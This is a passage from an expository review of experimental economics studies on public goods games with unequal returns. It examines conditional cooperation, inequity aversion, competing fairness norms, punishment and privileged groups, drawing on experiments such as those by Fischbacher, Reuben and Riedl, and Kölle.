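The rates of 90 and 50 percent are assumptions, but there is some reason to expect high-valuation players to match more closely. Baader, Gächter and colleagues studied social dilemmas in which one player moves first, and found that conditional cooperation was more common when players gained less by defecting. A high-valuation player gains less by keeping a token and so may be more willing to match, which means the first two explanations can both be true.

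### An experiment with unequal returns

Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2013), in *Heterogeneous reactions to heterogeneity in returns from public goods*, compared ordinary contributions with contribution tables in uniform and mixed groups. Their 228 subjects at the University of Konstanz played in groups of four with 20 tokens each. In the uniform version, everyone had a return of 0.4. In the mixed version, two members had a return of 0.5 and two had 0.3, so a token was worth 1.6 to the group in both versions. In a third version, players knew the group would have this mix but decided before learning their own return.

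Each subject made ordinary decisions and then filled in contribution tables for all three versions of the game. When players knew their returns, they answered once for the high return and once for the low one. Every figure below therefore includes all subjects, so differences between rows cannot come from differences between people. Nobody learned what the others had chosen until the end, when a die determined which game counted.

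| Returns in the group | Average ordinary contribution | Average entry in contribution table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 for everyone | 8.36 | 5.81 |
| Mixed, own return 0.5 | 8.59 | 6.31 |
| Mixed, own return 0.3 | 4.67 | 5.10 |
| Mixed, average of the two rows above | 6.63 | 5.70 |
| Mixed, own return unknown | 6.29 | 5.45 |

Mixing the returns reduced ordinary contributions by about a fifth, from 8.36 to 6.63 tokens. Contributions in the tables fell only from 5.81 to 5.70, which was not a statistically significant drop. Since expectations affect only the ordinary decision, Fischbacher and colleagues infer that mixed returns reduce giving mainly by making people more pessimistic about what their partners will give. They think players become more pessimistic because they no longer know which contribution norm the others follow, such as equal contributions or equal earnings.

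The version with unknown returns supports this reading. Each player had an even chance of a return of 0.3 or 0.5, so the expected return was 0.4, the same as in the uniform group. A player who considered only the expected return would have given the same amount in both, but ordinary contributions were 2.07 tokens lower with unknown returns. Dislike of risk does not seem to be the main reason, because the same risk lowered the average table entry by only 0.36 tokens. Compared with a mixed group in which players knew their returns, uncertainty reduced ordinary contributions by only another 0.34 tokens and table entries by only 0.25.

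However, the experimenters did not ask subjects what they expected others to contribute, so the evidence for pessimism is indirect. In the tables, people gave about half a token more for each one-token increase in the others' average contribution. At that rate, expectations would have had to fall by about three tokens to explain the drop in ordinary contributions, well above the 1.7-token drop itself. If people matched as closely as Fischbacher and Gächter's players did in actual play, expectations would have had to fall by only about two tokens. The tables may also understate the effect of mixing, because subjects could respond only to their partners' average contribution, even if they wanted to hold high-valuation and low-valuation partners to different standards.

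Matching does not readily explain the gap in giving between the two returns. A player with the high return has one high-valuation partner, while a player with the low return has two. A player who expects high-valuation players to give more and matches their partners' average should therefore give slightly more with the low return. The subjects instead gave less, so their own return clearly mattered. The difference was 3.9 tokens in their ordinary decisions, where they had to guess what the others would do, and 1.2 tokens in their tables.

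The ordinary contributions fit a combination of the two explanations. If raising a player's return from 0.4 to 0.5 increases giving as much as lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 reduces it, then each change shifts giving by about 2 tokens, and being in a mixed group lowers it by about 1.7. For high-valuation players the two effects nearly cancel, which would explain why they gave about the same as members of the uniform group. But the experiment had no uniform group with a return of 0.5, so it does not directly show how much more high-valuation players would have given among partners like themselves.

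The matching rates in the tables also differ much less than the 90 and 50 percent in the four-round example. For each one-token increase in the others' average contribution, subjects contributed about 0.54 more tokens with the high return and 0.46 more with the low one.

### How conditional cooperators reacted

In the uniform version, 63 percent of the Konstanz subjects were conditional cooperators, 23 percent were free riders and 10 percent had hump-shaped tables. Nearly all the free riders also entered zeros throughout the other tables. Among the 144 conditional cooperators, the average entry fell from 7.96 tokens in the uniform version to 7.27 in the mixed one, a statistically significant drop of about 9 percent. The average for players with hump-shaped tables rose instead, from 4.43 tokens to 5.66 with the low return and 7.02 with the high one.

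Some of this may be a statistical artefact. Fischbacher and colleagues sorted people by their answers in the uniform version, so someone who happened to fill in an unusually cooperative table was more likely to be classed as a conditional cooperator. That person's next table would probably be less cooperative even if the returns had stayed the same.

The modest average change combines very different individual reactions. The experimenters compared each conditional cooperator's tables in the mixed version with the same person's table in the uniform version and found six patterns:

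| Share of conditional cooperators | Average change in tokens with return of 0.3 | Average change in tokens with return of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 31.9% | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| 17.4% | −1.60 | +0.59 |
| 12.5% | −5.39 | +0.76 |
| 14.6% | +0.77 | +1.75 |
| 16.7% | −4.95 | −4.70 |
| 6.9% | +3.39 | +5.28 |

Almost a third of participants still matched others' contributions as before. Most of the overall decline came from people who cut their contributions sharply when they had the low return, and from those who cut them by nearly 5 tokens with either return. Fischbacher and colleagues account for much of the variation by assuming that people dislike unequal earnings but differ in which group members they compare themselves with. This assumption does not explain the two patterns in which people gave much less or much more whichever return they had.

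The six groups may be less distinct than they appear. They come from a cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar people and will produce groups even when people differ only by degree. Each person completed just one table for each return, so a table filled in carelessly could be mistaken for a strong reaction to inequality.

### How much of the matching is confusion

Contribution tables may exaggerate how many people want to match others. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play with computerised partners that collected no earnings, and Katuščák and Miklánek report that some players still cooperated conditionally. A player cannot treat such a partner fairly or unfairly, so those who matched it had probably misunderstood the game or were doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. Two of the studies with computerised partners were small (40 and 72 subjects)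 and relied on comparisons with published results from other people. But a later study with such partners, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), still classified 15 to 25 percent of subjects as conditional cooperators after a quiz that gave them the correct answers.

Katuščák and Miklánek tried to remove both confusion and the pressure to please in an experiment with 259 subjects in Prague. Subjects played in pairs with 10 tokens each and a return of 0.75. They had a sheet listing the earnings from every combination of choices, and the experimenters checked each person's quiz answers. Some subjects then stated how much they would give for each possible contribution by their partner, while others did so for each possible value of a random number unrelated to the partner.

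Subjects have no reason to give more when a random number is higher, but 28.6 percent of those in the second condition still counted as conditional cooperators. Katuščák and Miklánek suspected that a form with eleven separate answers encouraged people to vary them, so they let other subjects skip the form and either name one fixed contribution or have one drawn at random from a range they chose. With these options, only 4.6 percent appeared to match the random number, about as many as would if everyone answered at random. The share who matched a real partner fell from 65.0 to 39.7 percent.

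Subtracting the share who matched a random number from the share who matched a partner gives about 36 percentage points without the exits and 35 with them. A reasonable estimate is therefore that a little over a third of players in this game matched deliberately. This could be somewhat low, since naming one amount is less work than filling in eleven, and some people who would have matched may have named one amount instead.

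The exits also increased the share of people who gave a fixed positive amount, from 1.7 to 19.0 percent, and the share of free riders, from 20.0 to 36.5 percent. The form that subjects had to fill in may partly explain why Thöni and Volk found that players who give a fixed positive amount are very rare.

Fallucchi and colleagues tested the confusion objection differently, by having the same people fill in tables for four games. One was the standard linear game. In the other three, a selfish player earned the most by giving some tokens, and giving fewer than that left both the giver and the others worse off. Someone who copied the others out of confusion would have copied these low contributions too. Most of the people who matched one for one in the linear game avoided them, which suggests that they understood the payoffs and had chosen to match. Compliance with a social norm of cooperation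 was the explanation that best fitted their behaviour across the four games.

Baader and colleagues offer a partial defence. They had each subject play 64 social dilemmas and estimated how much of each person's behaviour was error. After allowing for error, most subjects placed a positive weight on other people's earnings. Conditional cooperation was also more common when defecting would have cost the first mover more, as one would expect if people care about their partners. Baader and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation results from how those concerns interact with the incentives in a particular game, rather than being a fixed trait. A count of conditional cooperators from a uniform game with a return of 0.4 may therefore be a poor guide to the number in a mixed group.

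The objection is weaker for Fischbacher and Gächter's ordinary rounds, where subjects chose a single amount and had no rows of answers to vary. About 10 percent of subjects filled in tables that fitted no recognised type, and Fischbacher and Gächter regard them as confused. The tables predicted actual contributions considerably better when these subjects were excluded.

### Players who give most at middling levels

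Hump-shaped players are especially difficult in a mixed group, because partners who value the good highly and give generously may push the average contribution past the point at which these players start to give less. Otsubo and colleagues used computer simulations to investigate how the hump-shaped rule could survive. Their simulated players gave everything, gave nothing, matched the others exactly, or followed the hump-shaped rule, matching the others up to half the endowment and then giving less as the others gave more. Over 50,000 generations, rules that earned more became more common. The good ranged from one that grew steadily with contributions to one that appeared almost all at once when the group's average contribution reached half the endowment, as in a threshold game.

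When the threshold was fairly steep, the outcome depended on group size. In groups of four, exact matchers made up about 96 percent of the population. In groups of 12, hump-shaped players made up 56 percent and players who gave everything made up 23 percent. The population in that case gave 56 percent of its endowment. In groups of 16, free riders were the largest type and giving fell to about 5 percent.

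A group of four with 20 tokens each illustrates why hump-shaped players and full contributors can coexist. If one member always gives 20 and the other three follow the hump-shaped rule, those three settle at 8 tokens each, because each has partners who average 12 and so gives 20 minus 12. The group's average is 11, just above half, whereas four hump-shaped players would never average more than 10. The full contributor can therefore determine whether the group gets the good, and may earn more by giving everything than by following the same rule as the others.

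Adding hump-shaped players to the simulations raised total giving in medium-sized and large groups, but slightly lowered it in small groups where exact matchers could sustain cooperation without them. The benefit also depended on hump-shaped players not cutting back before the group reached the threshold. It is unknown whether real people adjust to a threshold in this way, and all the simulated players valued the good equally. In a linear game with four players, a high-valuation player who always gave 20 tokens would eventually bring three exact matchers up to 20 each, but three hump-shaped players would stay at 8 each.

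## The case that unequal returns divide players over what is fair

The third explanation is that people want to give their fair share but disagree about what that share is when returns are unequal. A high-valuation player who gives only as much as the others may sincerely believe that everybody owes the same amount, while a low-valuation partner may be just as sincere in believing that this player owes twice as much. Even a player who wants to match the others, but gains less from the good than they do, has to decide what counts as matching.

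### Equal contributions and equal earnings

The conflict follows from the payoff formula. If two players have the same endowment, subtracting one player's earnings from the other's gives

*earningsᵢ − earningsⱼ = (mᵢ − mⱼ) × G − (gᵢ − gⱼ)*

Equal contributions produce equal earnings when every player gets the same return from the good. In a mixed group, they leave the high-valuation player ahead by the difference in returns multiplied by the group's total contribution, and the gap closes only if that player contributes more than the others.

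In the earlier four-player example, suppose the two players with a return of 0.5 each give *H* tokens and the two with a return of 0.3 each give *L*. The total is 2*H* + 2*L*, so equal earnings require

*H − L = 0.2 × (2H + 2L)*

Players earn equal amounts when 0.6*H* = 1.4*L*, where *H* and *L* are the contributions of each high- and low-valuation player. High-valuation players must therefore give 7/3 as much as low-valuation players. If they give 14 tokens each and the low-valuation players give 6 each, everyone earns 26. If all four give 10, total contributions are still 40, but the high-valuation players earn 30 each and the others earn 22.

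### Putting a price on inequality

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 a utility function, a formula for how much a person values an outcome, that includes a dislike of such gaps. For player *i* in a group of *n*, it is

*Uᵢ = yᵢ − [αᵢ / (n − 1)] × Σ max(yⱼ − yᵢ, 0) − [βᵢ / (n − 1)] × Σ max(yᵢ − yⱼ, 0)*

where *yᵢ* is the player's own earnings and each sum runs over the other players. The first sum adds up how far the player is behind those who earn more, and *α* measures how much the player minds this. The second sum adds up how far the player is ahead of those who earn less, and *β* measures how much the player minds that. Dividing by *n* − 1 turns each sum into an average over the other players. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that *β* is below 1, so nobody would throw money away just to reduce their own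 lead.

Baranski, Reuben and Riedl (2025), in *The Role of Fairness Ideals in Coordination Failure and Success*, cite average values of 0.43 for *α* and 0.29 for *β* from earlier research. If all four players in the example give their full 20 tokens, the high-valuation players earn 40 and the low-valuation players earn 24. A low-valuation player with the average *α* values this outcome at 24 − 0.43 × (16 + 16)/3, or about 19.4. If nobody gives, everyone earns 20 and there are no gaps, so this player prefers no cooperation to full cooperation.

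The same function can produce conditional cooperation. In a uniform group with a return of 0.4, a player might have given less than each of three partners, who all gave the same amount. Another token would cost the player 0.6 and earn each partner 0.4, shrinking the player's lead in earnings over each of them by 1. Giving it is worthwhile if *β* is above 0.6. Once the player has caught up with the partners' contributions, a further token would cost money and put the player behind in earnings, so the player stops. The average *β* of 0.29 is well below 0.6, so inequity aversion can explain widespread matching only if its strength varies a great deal between people.

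### Whom players compare themselves with

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, players compare themselves with everyone in the group. Fischbacher and colleagues worked out what happens if some players compare themselves only with partners who have the same return, or only with partners who have the other return. The table applies their results to a player whose three partners give an average of 10 tokens, and adds how large the player's *β* must be for giving that amount to be worthwhile.

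| Player compares earnings with | High-valuation player gives | Low-valuation player gives | *β* needed with high return | *β* needed with low return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own type only | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Everyone | 16.2 | 5.3 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Other type only | 20 | 3.3 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The middle row is based on partners who already divide their contributions so that they all earn the same, and the other two rows are based on partners who each give 10. A low-valuation player who gives *g* earns the same as the high-valuation partners when 10 − *g* = 0.2 × (30 + *g*), so *g* is a third of what each partner gives. By the same calculation, a high-valuation player has to give twice as much as each partner to earn the same as they do.

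Two high-valuation players who feel equally strongly about inequality could therefore give 10 and 20 tokens in the same situation. Almost a third of the conditional cooperators in the Konstanz experiment filled in the table the same way whether or not returns were equal. They may have looked only at their own type, but they may also have thought everyone should contribute equally, or settled for matching the average because they could not see who had given what.

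The function predicts less accurately when players do not know which return they will get. In that case, it predicts that even strongly averse players will give at most 35 percent of the others' average, because giving too much when their return is low would bother them more than giving too little when it is high. But table entries in Konstanz barely fell. A dislike of unequal earnings may still matter, but people do not seem to weigh it quite as the function assumes.

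### What uninvolved people consider fair

Players' contributions reflect their views on fairness only indirectly, since self-interest and expectations also affect what they give. In *Enforcement of contribution norms in public good games with heterogeneous populations*, Reuben and Riedl (2013) therefore also surveyed 225 Amsterdam students who had not played the game and had nothing at stake. The students read the game's instructions, answered questions about the rules, and each judged one type of group as a neutral arbitrator.

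All groups had three members. In the uniform group, everyone had 20 points and a return of 0.5. In the mixed group, one member had a return of 0.75 instead. In the other two types of group, returns were equal but one member had 40 points. That member could contribute all 40 in one type and no more than 20 in the other.

In the mixed group, the high-valuation member must give twice as much as each low-valuation member to equalize earnings, and 1.5 times as much to contribute in proportion to returns. If the two low-valuation members give 8 points each, the high-valuation member would have to give 8 under equal contributions, 12 under proportionality and 16 under equal earnings.

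When Reuben and Riedl asked what each member should give, the most common answer for every type of group was the maximum. But 59 percent chose it for the uniform group and only 31 percent for the mixed one. They then asked what two members should give if the third gave less than the maximum, which separates the norms more clearly:

| Type of group | Equal contributions | Proportional to endowment or return | Equal earnings | Maximum regardless | Other |
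|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 74% | – | – | 13% | 13% |
| One richer member, same limit for all | 32% | 24% | 14% | 3% | 27% |
| One richer member, higher limit | 12% | 36% | 26% | 2% | 24% |
| One member with a higher return | 16% | 24% | 29% | 0% | 31% |

All the relative norms call for equal contributions in the uniform group, so the first column includes them all. Unequal returns produced the widest spread of opinion. Over half the respondents thought the high-valuation member should give more, but they disagreed on how much more. Strict scoring explains some of the "other" answers, since allowing an error of one point per answer reduced them from 26 to 17 percent across all types of group.

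### The norms that players enforced

Reuben and Riedl then had 210 other people play the game for ten periods in fixed groups. Everyone could see each member's endowment, return, contribution and earnings. In some groups players could also punish one another after each period, paying 1 point to take 3 from another member. Average contributions over the ten periods were:

| Type of group | Member who differs, no punishment | Other members, no punishment | Member who differs, with punishment | Other members, with punishment |
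|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | – | 4.2 | – | 16.2 |
| One richer member, same limit for all | 9.4 | 6.8 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
| One richer member, higher limit | 9.1 | 7.5 | 28.3 | 15.4 |
| One member with a higher return | 9.9 | 8.6 | 14.6 | 12.2 |

Without punishment, contributions fell over time in every type of group. High-valuation players gave only slightly more than their partners, far less than twice as much, and in the last five periods the difference was not statistically significant. So although most onlookers thought these players should give more, that view had little effect when nobody could enforce it. The lack of an agreed norm did not visibly reduce giving either, since the mixed groups gave more than the uniform ones. But each of these two types had only seven groups, and contributions varied widely between groups.

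Punishment raised contributions least in the mixed groups. Low-valuation players gave 3.6 points more with punishment, an increase that was not significant at the 5 percent level, while members of uniform groups gave 12 points more.

Four of the ten mixed groups with punishment reached full contributions in at least five periods, about the same proportion as the uniform groups. At full contributions, the high-valuation member earns 45 points before any punishment and the others earn 30 each, so low-valuation players in these groups accepted a large gap in earnings. In the other six mixed groups, high-valuation players contributed an average of 11.7 points and low-valuation players 8.7.

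To find out which norms players were trying to enforce, Reuben and Riedl examined how punishment depended on the contributions of both the punisher and the target. For each pair of roles, they estimated a number *μ*, where the punisher seems to expect the target to give *μ*/(1 − *μ*) times what the punisher gives. A *μ* of 0.5 means that the target should give the same amount as the punisher, and 0.67 means that the target should give twice as much. They used only the groups that had not achieved full contributions for at least half the game, because the norms are hard to tell apart when everyone gives the maximum.

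In groups where one member was richer, the richer and poorer members enforced roughly the same norm. If the richer member could give up to 40 points, both punished as though that member should give about twice as much as the others. If the limit was 20 for everyone, both enforced equal contributions, although the richer member ended up with much more money. In the mixed groups, low-valuation players punished the high-valuation member as though that member should give twice as much (*μ* = 0.67), which would equalise earnings, whereas high-valuation players punished their partners as though everyone should give the same (*μ* = 0.49).

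This is the most direct evidence that unequal returns divide players over fairness, but it comes from only six groups. When Reuben and Riedl included the groups that had reached full contributions, the norm that low-valuation players enforced moved towards equal contributions and the disagreement largely disappeared. A range of values for low-valuation players also fit the data almost equally well, perhaps because different groups enforced different norms.

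Reuben and Riedl suggest that some players may have thought that those with a high return deserved it and did not have to give more because of it. People who stand to gain most from cancer research, for example, may not be expected to donate more to it than anyone else.

### Knowing who gave what

Players can hold high-valuation partners to a different standard only if they can tell what those partners gave. *Heterogeneous Productivity in Voluntary Public Good Provision* (Fellner, Iida and colleagues, 2011) tested how this kind of information affects giving. Its players differed in productivity, not in how much they valued the good. A point from a high-productivity player added 3.99 points to the group project's payout, and a point from a low-productivity player added 1.33.

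Fellner and colleagues paid players nothing from their own contributions, so that contributing would not cost the more productive players less. Each player in a group of six received a quarter of what four others, two of each productivity type, had produced. Contributing a point therefore cost every player one point, and both types gained equally from the project.

The 162 students in Jena played in fixed groups for 15 periods with 17 points each per period. All of them knew their own productivity and saw every individual contribution, but they received different amounts of further information:

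| What players knew | High-productivity players gave | Low-productivity players gave |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own productivity | 43% of endowment | 42% of endowment |
| Also that the group had three members of each type | 50% | 59% |
| Also which type had made each contribution | 62% | 50% |

High-productivity players gave more than the others only when labels showed which type of player had made each contribution. Fellner and colleagues had expected the labels to strengthen whatever pattern appeared without them, but the labels reversed it. High-productivity players may have felt more pressure to give once others could see what their type had contributed, though the experiment did not test this.

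Fellner and colleagues interpret the second row as a sign that players wanted both types to add equal amounts to the project. But that would have required low-productivity players to give three times as many points as high-productivity players, and they gave less than 1.2 times as many. Each level of information also had only nine groups, and members reacted to one another throughout, so the statistical tests on 2,430 separate decisions probably make the differences look more certain than they are. In an earlier version of the paper, Fellner, Iida and colleagues (2010) found no conclusive support for any single norm, which seems the safer reading.

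They also suggest that information explains why high-valuation players in Fisher and colleagues' experiment stopped holding back after a reminder that private values could differ. The parallel is loose, because the reminder did not reveal who had given what. In Jena, telling players about the two types without labelling contributions left high-productivity players giving less than their partners. The Jena results still suggest that what players know about one another can change which type gives more, even when the payoffs stay the same. Whether labels would also make high-valuation players give more is an open question, because Fisher and colleagues' experiment did not use them.

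### Choosing the norm that costs least

In Reuben and Riedl's mixed groups, each type of player enforced the norm that favoured it, which was equal contributions for high-valuation players and equal earnings for low-valuation players. If people simply adopt whichever norm costs them least, their disagreement about fairness is a form of self-interest, and the third explanation adds little to the first.

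The Amsterdam questionnaire is some evidence against this objection, because the respondents disagreed even though they had nothing to gain. Baranski and colleagues tested the objection more directly by asking players who already knew their own role to choose what each member of a different group should contribute. The players made this choice before playing, knowing that the experimenters might carry it out with real money. In the threshold game, each of four players had 30 points, and the group received the good if contributions reached 60. In the mixed groups, the good was worth 60 points to two members and 30 to the other two.

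Equal contributions meant 15 points from everyone. Contributions in proportion to benefits meant 20 from each high-valuation member and 10 from each low-valuation member, and equal earnings meant 30 from each high-valuation member and nothing from the others. Low-valuation players assigned an average of 18.0 percent of the total to the low-valuation members, while high-valuation players assigned them 29.6 percent. People therefore leaned towards the norm that favoured their own role, but even high-valuation players thought that members like themselves should contribute about 70 percent, slightly more than their share of the benefits.

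Most of the disagreement was between people in the same role. Baranski and colleagues measured how far each person's proposal was from the average. In the mixed groups, the typical distance was 10.0 points for all players, 9.9 among low-valuation players alone and 8.1 among high-valuation players alone. In uniform groups it was 1.5. If self-interest were the main cause, people in the same role would largely have agreed.

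However, these proposals cost players nothing, and the bias may be stronger when their own money is at stake. In the first round of the game, 36 percent of players in the mixed groups contributed what they had said someone in their role should give, compared with 80 percent in uniform groups. Some may have abandoned their principles to save money. Others may have been adjusting to partners they expected to disagree, since nearly half expected even the other member with the same return to propose something different.

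Later rounds are better evidence that fairness matters in its own right. When groups with unequal benefits or endowments reached one of the three fair divisions, they kept to one in the next round 91 percent of the time. When they raised exactly 60 points in some other way, they did so again only 58 percent of the time. In both cases no player could earn more by changing their contribution alone, so money does not explain the difference.

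Groups that agree on a norm may still not contribute everything. Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2015), in *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*, let players with unequal returns talk and transfer money to one another. Sixteen of the 17 mixed groups settled on a contribution rule, but only four contributed fully, while every group with equal returns did. Most of the mixed groups chose rules that put equal earnings ahead of the highest total earnings or compromised between the two, although the members with higher returns could have compensated the others afterwards.

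## Whether high-valuation players hold back because others free-ride

A high-valuation player with a return of 0.75 per token who gives only half their tokens may be reacting to partners who free-ride, or may believe that everyone should give the same amount. They may also just be saving money, since they are 0.25 better off for every token they keep. A player with a return of 1.5 has no financial reason to hold back, because keeping a token costs them 0.5 whatever the others do.

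In a privileged group, a high-valuation player who cares only about their own return will give everything in every round, apart from mistakes, whatever their partners do. One who matches others will give less after their partners have given little, even though this loses them money. Under the fairness explanation, a player who believes in equal contributions will also hold back when partners give little, but one who wants equal earnings will not, because holding back doesn't even out earnings in this game. Privileged groups are therefore a good test of the own-return view, but researchers can't easily use them to distinguish matching from a norm of equal contributions.

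### Eight privileged groups

Reuben and Riedl (2009) compared eight privileged groups in Amsterdam (one return of 1.5 and two of 0.5) with seven uniform groups in which everyone had 0.5. The same three people stayed together for ten rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. The averages per round were:

| | Uniform groups | Privileged groups |
|---|---|---|
| High-valuation player gives | – | 17.03 |
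| Each low-valuation player gives | 4.21 | 4.50 |
| Whole group gives | 12.63 | 26.04 |
| High-valuation player earns | – | 42.01 |
| Each low-valuation player earns | 22.10 | 28.51 |

The high-valuation players gave nearly four times as much as their partners, so their own return clearly affected how much they gave. But they gave about three tokens less than would have maximized their own earnings, and the difference was statistically significant. This reduced their earnings by about 1.5 tokens per round and each partner's earnings by the same amount.

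Reuben and Riedl then tested whether the high-valuation players were responding to what their two partners had given in the previous round. They used a Tobit regression, which accounts for the 20-token limit on giving. For each token less that the partners had given in total, the amount the high-valuation player wanted to give fell by an estimated 0.75 tokens (p = 0.033). Actual giving fell by less, because players who wanted to give 22 or 25 tokens could give only 20.

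High-valuation players gave less as the game went on, but their giving jumped in the last round. The Tobit regression estimates the jump at 89 tokens, which is impossible because a player could give at most 20. Tobit can produce such an estimate when everyone is at the limit, so probably all or nearly all eight high-valuation players gave 20. The group totals fit this reading, averaging 20.37 tokens in the last round, about what a group would give if the high-valuation player gave all 20 and the other two gave nothing.

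### Why a dislike of unequal earnings cannot explain it

Suppose the high-valuation player gives *h* tokens and the partners give *a* and *b*, for a total of *G*. The high-valuation player's lead over the partner who gives *a* is

*(20 − h + 1.5G) − (20 − a + 0.5G) = G − h + a = 2a + b*

The size of the high-valuation player's lead depends only on the partners' contributions. If the partners give 4 tokens each, a high-valuation player who gives 20 tokens finishes 12 tokens ahead of each partner, and so does one who gives none.

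When a high-valuation player keeps a token, each of the three players earns 0.5 less, so the gaps between their earnings stay the same. In Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, the player's own earnings fall and both inequality terms are unchanged, so a high-valuation player should contribute everything, however strongly they dislike being ahead or behind. Concern for the group's total earnings or for its poorest member leads to the same choice. As Reuben and Riedl point out, no theory in which people care only about these features of the final earnings can explain why the players held back.

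Under the same function, low-valuation players have good reason to free-ride, because each token they give lowers their own earnings by 0.5 tokens and puts them another 2 tokens behind the high-valuation player. Earnings are equal only when both low-valuation players give nothing. A high-valuation player who believes in equal contributions would see giving nothing as free-riding, while a partner who believes in equal earnings would see it as fair.

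### Error, spite and retaliation

Mistakes could easily account for the average. A player who means to give 20 tokens but gives a random number in three rounds out of ten will average 17. But mistakes should become rarer with practice, as they did in Palfrey and Prisbrey's Barcelona experiment, where players with returns above 1 learned to give more. Reuben and Riedl's high-valuation players instead gave less over time until the last round. Random mistakes also would not depend on what a player's partners had just done.

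Confused imitation is harder to rule out. Katuščák and Miklánek found that some people match even a random number when the form encourages them to vary their answers. A high-valuation player who copied their partners without noticing the cost would produce the same correlation as one who was punishing them. But a player who was only copying would have given very little in the last round, when the partners were giving least.

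Other experiments give some support to spite, a wish to make others worse off. Reuben and Riedl cite Saijo and Nakamura (1995), who reported it in groups where every member had a return above 1. In those groups, a player who keeps a token loses money but gets one token further ahead of everyone else. In a privileged group, keeping a token doesn't improve the high-valuation player's position relative to the others. A player who enjoyed seeing others lose money might still pay 0.5 to take 0.5 from each of two partners, but a constant taste for this would not make them hold back more after the partners had given little, and it would not disappear in the last round.

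High-valuation players may have been retaliating against free-riders, which would fit both the correlation and the decline. Reuben and Riedl conclude that these players were conditional cooperators who "punished" low contributions by lowering their own. In other groups, where players could pay to punish one another directly, Reuben and Riedl found no such link between the high-valuation player's giving and the partners' earlier contributions, as would be expected if holding back had been a substitute for direct punishment.

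The last round suggests that the players were trying to influence their partners rather than venting anger. Anger should have been strongest then, because the partners were giving almost nothing, but there were no later rounds left to influence. In earlier rounds, holding back could have raised a high-valuation player's total earnings. Each token they keep costs them 0.5, and each extra token a partner gives earns them 1.5, so they gain overall if each token kept leads the partners to give more than a third of a token extra later. On this reading, high-valuation players followed their own interests over the whole game rather than one round at a time.

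### How much the regression can bear

These findings depend on eight high-valuation players and one regression. The estimate of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.35, so the data are compatible with a true value anywhere from just above zero to about 1.4. Reuben and Riedl report standard errors that allow for uneven variation but mention no adjustment for repeated decisions by the same eight people. With such an adjustment, the result might no longer be significant.

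The regression accounts for the last round but not for any gradual trend before it. Contributions from both types fell over time, so they would be correlated even if neither type affected the other. Differences between groups could also produce a correlation. If some high-valuation players were generous from the start and their partners responded by giving more, the high-valuation players would wrongly appear to be following their partners.

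Kölle's experiment in Cologne, which compared unequal valuations with unequal productivity, was a larger test. It included 16 privileged groups with the same returns of 1.5 and 0.5, which played ten rounds before anyone could punish. The high-valuation players gave an average of 15.93 tokens and their partners 6.38, so the shortfall was slightly larger this time. Kölle also related the high-valuation players' giving to their partners' giving in the previous round, but allowed for a trend over time and for repeated decisions within each group. When the partners' average fell by one token, the high-valuation player gave about 0.34 tokens less, an effect that was significant at the 10 percent level but not quite at 5 percent. The last-round effect was small, which gives less support to the idea that players held back to influence later rounds.

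A comparison within Kölle's experiment also raises some doubt. In another 15 groups, one member was three times as productive as the others, so each token that member gave returned 1.5 to everyone in the group. The partners of these high-productivity players gave 12.64 tokens on average, about twice as much as the partners of high-valuation players. Yet the high-productivity players gave 16.19 tokens, almost exactly as much as the high-valuation players. They should have given clearly more if high-valuation players hold back mainly because others free-ride.

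One possible explanation is that players with returns above 1 fall about four tokens short whatever their partners do, perhaps through error. But high-productivity players also have a reason to hold back that high-valuation players lack, because every token they give puts them one token further behind each partner who keeps theirs. In Fehr and Schmidt's function, a high-productivity player who is behind both partners will keep a token if *α* is above 0.5. The two shortfalls could therefore have different causes and be similar in size only by coincidence. Within the high-productivity groups, players gave less after their partners had given less, and that effect was clearly significant.

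### Withdrawal in a one-shot game

A test without repeated rounds gives little evidence that people will give up earnings to hold back when others free-ride. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) used contribution-table games to check whether players match others' contributions out of confusion. In one of these games, each of four players had 20 tokens and earned the most by giving exactly seven, whatever the others gave. Each of the first seven tokens earned a player more in the group account than in the private one, as it would for a high-valuation player in a privileged group.

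A player who gave nothing when others gave nothing would have kept those seven tokens too. In that game, this would have cost the player £1.47 and each of the three partners £2.80. People who matched others one for one in the standard linear game typically did not do this. In their most typical contribution table, they gave seven tokens when others gave less than seven, and matched others almost exactly when others gave more.

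The result fits the idea that high-valuation players hold back to influence later rounds, since this game had no later rounds. It could also mean that people retaliate only against partners who have actually let them down, not against a low contribution listed in a table. A partner who gave nothing also wasn't free-riding in the usual sense, because giving nothing cost that partner money too.

Players with returns above 1 gave less than all their tokens in both Amsterdam and Cologne, so the shortfall is well established. The most likely explanation of the Amsterdam results is that these players held back because their partners free-rode, but the direct evidence comes from two regressions on a total of 24 groups, and only one result was significant at the usual level. Even if this explanation is right, high-valuation players held back only modestly, giving an average of about 85 percent of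 their tokens in Amsterdam and just under 80 percent in Cologne.

### Whether others respond to giving that costs the giver nothing

In Reuben and Riedl's privileged groups, a low-valuation player's partners gave about 10.8 tokens on average, compared with 4.2 in the uniform groups. Players who matched their partners' average would have given far more in the privileged groups, but the low-valuation players gave only 0.3 tokens more, which was not a significant difference. Similarly, in Kölle's regression, low-valuation players followed each other's contributions closely but barely responded to the high-valuation player's.

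The other players may not have seen the high-valuation player's contributions as generous. Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2011) tested this idea in *Leading with(out) Sacrifice?*, using teams where one member had a stronger incentive to contribute than the others. In one setting, this member still lost money by contributing, while in the other, contributing was their best choice whatever the others did. The other members were more inclined to cooperate when this member's contributions were a sacrifice.

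Kölle's high-productivity players complicate this explanation, because they also gained from every token they gave, yet their partners responded to them. This may be because, unlike high-valuation players, they risked ending up poorer than their partners. Partners may therefore judge a contribution partly by how much the giver ends up with relative to everyone else, as well as by whether the giver loses money.

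Weisser (2012), in *Leading by Words in Privileged Groups*, found that members of privileged groups who could not communicate may have given less when the others stood to gain more from the good. Together with the Amsterdam and Cologne results, this suggests that one player's high return can discourage the others from giving. The free-riding that high-valuation players react to may therefore be partly a response to their own higher returns.

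### High-valuation players who lose by giving

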